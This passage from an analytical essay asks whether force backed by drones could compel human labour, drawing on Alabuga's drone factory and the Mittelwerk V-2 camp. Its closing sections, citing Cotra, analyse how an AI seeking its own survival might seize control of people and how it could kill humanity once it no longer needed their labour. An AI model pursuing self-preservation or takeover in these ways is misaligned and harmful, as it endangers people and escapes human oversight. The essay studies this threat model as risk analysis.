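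The total number of women who have worked there is unclear. The Associated Press counted about 200 African women at the factory in 2024, while The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 1,000 had joined the programme since it began. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Investigation Identifies Around 50 Women from African Countries Recruited to Work* (2026) described newly obtained documents about some 50 workers and ten Russian recruiters. Recruitment was still expanding. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia lures African women with fake career programs to build drones* (2026) reported that Ghana and the Democratic Republic of Congo had signed agreements with Alabuga a few weeks earlier to employ young people there.

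Guards watch the dormitories around the clock, facial recognition controls the entrances, and workers may not bring phones into the factory. One woman said managers encouraged workers to inform on one another. DroneXL (2026) cites reports that managers have also seized passports to stop workers from quitting. Some women could not leave even without these controls, because they cannot afford the journey home.

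The students are under similar pressure. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) describes a form in which they consent to phone searches. Students who leave may have to repay their tuition and housing, and one expelled student owed almost 100,000 roubles. A student told the outlet that psychologists stand beside the security guards with questionnaires about patriotism and can stop anyone for a check.

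*Who is making Russia's drones?* (2025), by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, found evidence of misleading recruitment and repressive conditions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the report also concluded that the programme meets several of the conditions for human trafficking. But many of the students seem to work willingly. In summer 2025 the zone began training volunteers to fly drones against incoming Ukrainian ones, and hundreds of students signed up. Managers probably would not have offered this training if they had feared a revolt.

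### What Alabuga's workers produced

The Alabuga factory greatly exceeded its plans. The leaked documents set a target of 6,000 drones a year by 2025, and the factory had built 4,500 by autumn 2024. Zhmailo (2025) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russian factories were making up to 170 drones a day in May 2025, or about 62,000 a year. Ukrainian intelligence believed that Russia planned to make 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. These totals may include drones from other factories, but Alabuga is the largest.

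Under the original plan, just over 2,600 workers would make those 6,000 drones. At 1,800 hours a year each, that is about 780 hours of labour per drone, compared with 27 minutes of final assembly for a small FPV at Vyrii. The Alabuga figure includes engineers, managers and the people who make the airframes, and the factory has probably become more efficient since. The figure still suggests a force relying on long-range drones would have to command many workers.

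The foreign women mostly do the easier jobs. Faragasso and Albright note that making the airframe involves many simple steps that inexperienced people can learn quickly. At least 100 students and ten staff trained in Iran for two months in 2023 to learn the harder work. The planned engineering and management teams were each to have three senior staff for every four student interns, though outstanding older students could fill some of the senior posts.

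The quality of the work is harder to judge. The Associated Press analysed about 2,000 Shahed attacks from late July 2024 onwards and found that about 95 percent of the drones hit no discernible target. Albright suspected poor craftsmanship was partly to blame, but Ukraine's air defences had also improved, and Russia was launching decoys without warheads. None of the women mentions sabotage in the published accounts, but anyone who had committed it would have had good reason not to tell a reporter.

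Alabuga is strong evidence that people with little experience, some of them deceived, can build a fairly complex weapon in large numbers. It only weakly supports the idea that armed drones could make them do it, because Russia relied mainly on wages, debt, distance from home and lies, backed by human guards and a functioning state.

### Prisoners at Mittelwerk

Nazi Germany relied much more on terror. At Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen, concentration camp prisoners built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The V-2 was far more complicated than a Geran. Production ran from around the start of 1944 until spring 1945.

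The historian Michael Neufeld describes the factory in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995). From September 1944 it made more than 600 missiles in most months, and it made nearly 6,000 in all. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps, which supplied the labour, and about 20,000 died. Most prisoners dug tunnels or did other construction work and never assembled a missile.

The factory needed many willing people too. SS guards ran the camp, with help from soldiers transferred from the air force. German civilian engineers and foremen directed the work and inspected the results, while kapos, prisoners with special privileges, drove the others on. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun went to the Buchenwald camp to look for prisoners with technical skills. Even there, managers used rewards as well as fear, handing out vouchers for good work.

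Some prisoners sabotaged the missiles, for example by making weak welds or leaving parts loose. The SS hanged about 200 people for alleged sabotage and forced other prisoners to watch. It also used informers to break up the camp's resistance in late 1944.

Nobody knows how many missiles the saboteurs ruined. The V-2 had design faults that made many of them fail anyway, and inspectors caught some of the bad work. The hangings do not settle the question either, because the SS could treat an honest mistake as sabotage.

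At Mittelwerk, terror extracted skilled handwork for more than a year. Whether this could have lasted is unclear, because the camps were killing prisoners and replacing them with people whom German forces had captured elsewhere. A drone force that treated workers the same way would need a steady supply of new prisoners, and people or machines able to seize and move them.

### Strikes, skills and suppliers

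Workers who want to resist have three main advantages. They can stop work together, they know things their controller does not, and some of them are out of its reach.

Modern surveillance makes a strike harder to organise. The SS needed informers to learn what prisoners were planning, whereas software could monitor every conversation and message in a factory. Managers can also divide the workforce. The leaked Alabuga documents show segregated assembly lines, and workers from many countries may have no common language. Ukrainian intelligence said Russia also planned to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans, whose own government could punish them if they disobeyed.

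But surveillance cannot create workers. Zhmailo reports that Russia's defence industry employs about 4 million people and is short of another 400,000, although the state has plenty of police. The promoters of Alabuga Polytechnic have therefore bought hundreds of placements on Russian YouTube channels, with a combined 338 million views. According to official figures cited by DW, more than 111,000 African workers arrived in Russia in 2024, about 50% more than in 2022. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with drones, but their number shows how much labour even a heavily armed state obtains by offering jobs.

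Skilled workers can resist without striking. They can work slowly, hide what they know or blame the machine. Much of what technicians know about a particular machine isn't written down. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra replied that companies will want to train AI on this knowledge because automating skilled jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The head cameras used to monitor workers for disobedience in Cotra's scenario would help by recording how they solved each problem. The cameras would not record how hard a worker pressed or pulled, information Brooks considers essential to dexterity. An AI directing human hands could do without some of that information because the worker would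 still have a sense of touch.

Suppliers are the hardest people to coerce. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* describes how Russia first imported complete drones and kits from Iran, then moved towards making them itself with Chinese help. The guards at Alabuga have no power over workers in a Chinese electronics factory, so Russia has to buy the parts and hope that China keeps selling them. A controller who wanted to obtain everything by threat instead of buying it would have to conquer and guard its suppliers and their suppliers.

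Force is likely to work best as a supplement to pay. The controller could pay most people, threaten a few whose skills are scarce, and use armed drones to protect the factories and the money. Ordinary states already work much like this. The second premise is therefore more convincing when "under threat or for pay" means mostly pay, but then much less of the controller's power comes from the drones.

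### Destroying, ruling and surviving without people

How much human labour a controller needs depends on its goal. Destruction needs the least, because people can do the work in advance. The Spiderweb drones were already armed and loaded when pilots in Kyiv launched them. A controller that wanted to strike only once could rely on a stockpile that paid workers had built without knowing how it would be used. If they then refused to build more, it would be too late to prevent the strike. A longer campaign on the scale of Ukraine's would soon use up the stockpile.

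Ruling people takes more labour, but the people being ruled provide most of it. They keep growing the food, running the power stations and repairing the roads. The ruler mainly needs enough loyal or obedient people to do the policing that machines cannot. In a hostile city of a million people, that could still mean about 10,000. A government that seized power in its own country would probably need fewer, because many residents would cooperate.

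Surviving without people is much harder. Cotra argues that an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency before it could drive humanity extinct, because otherwise its power plants and chip factories would fail. This assumes the AI wants to survive, since one that did not care could kill people without first finding a replacement for their labor.

An AI that wanted to survive but still needed human hands would have reason to keep people alive and to control them. How safe everyone else would be depends on how many workers it needed. To keep tens of millions of specialised workers fed, housed and trained, it would have to preserve a large part of the human economy. If it needed only a few thousand who could all work in one place, it could guard them in a single town.
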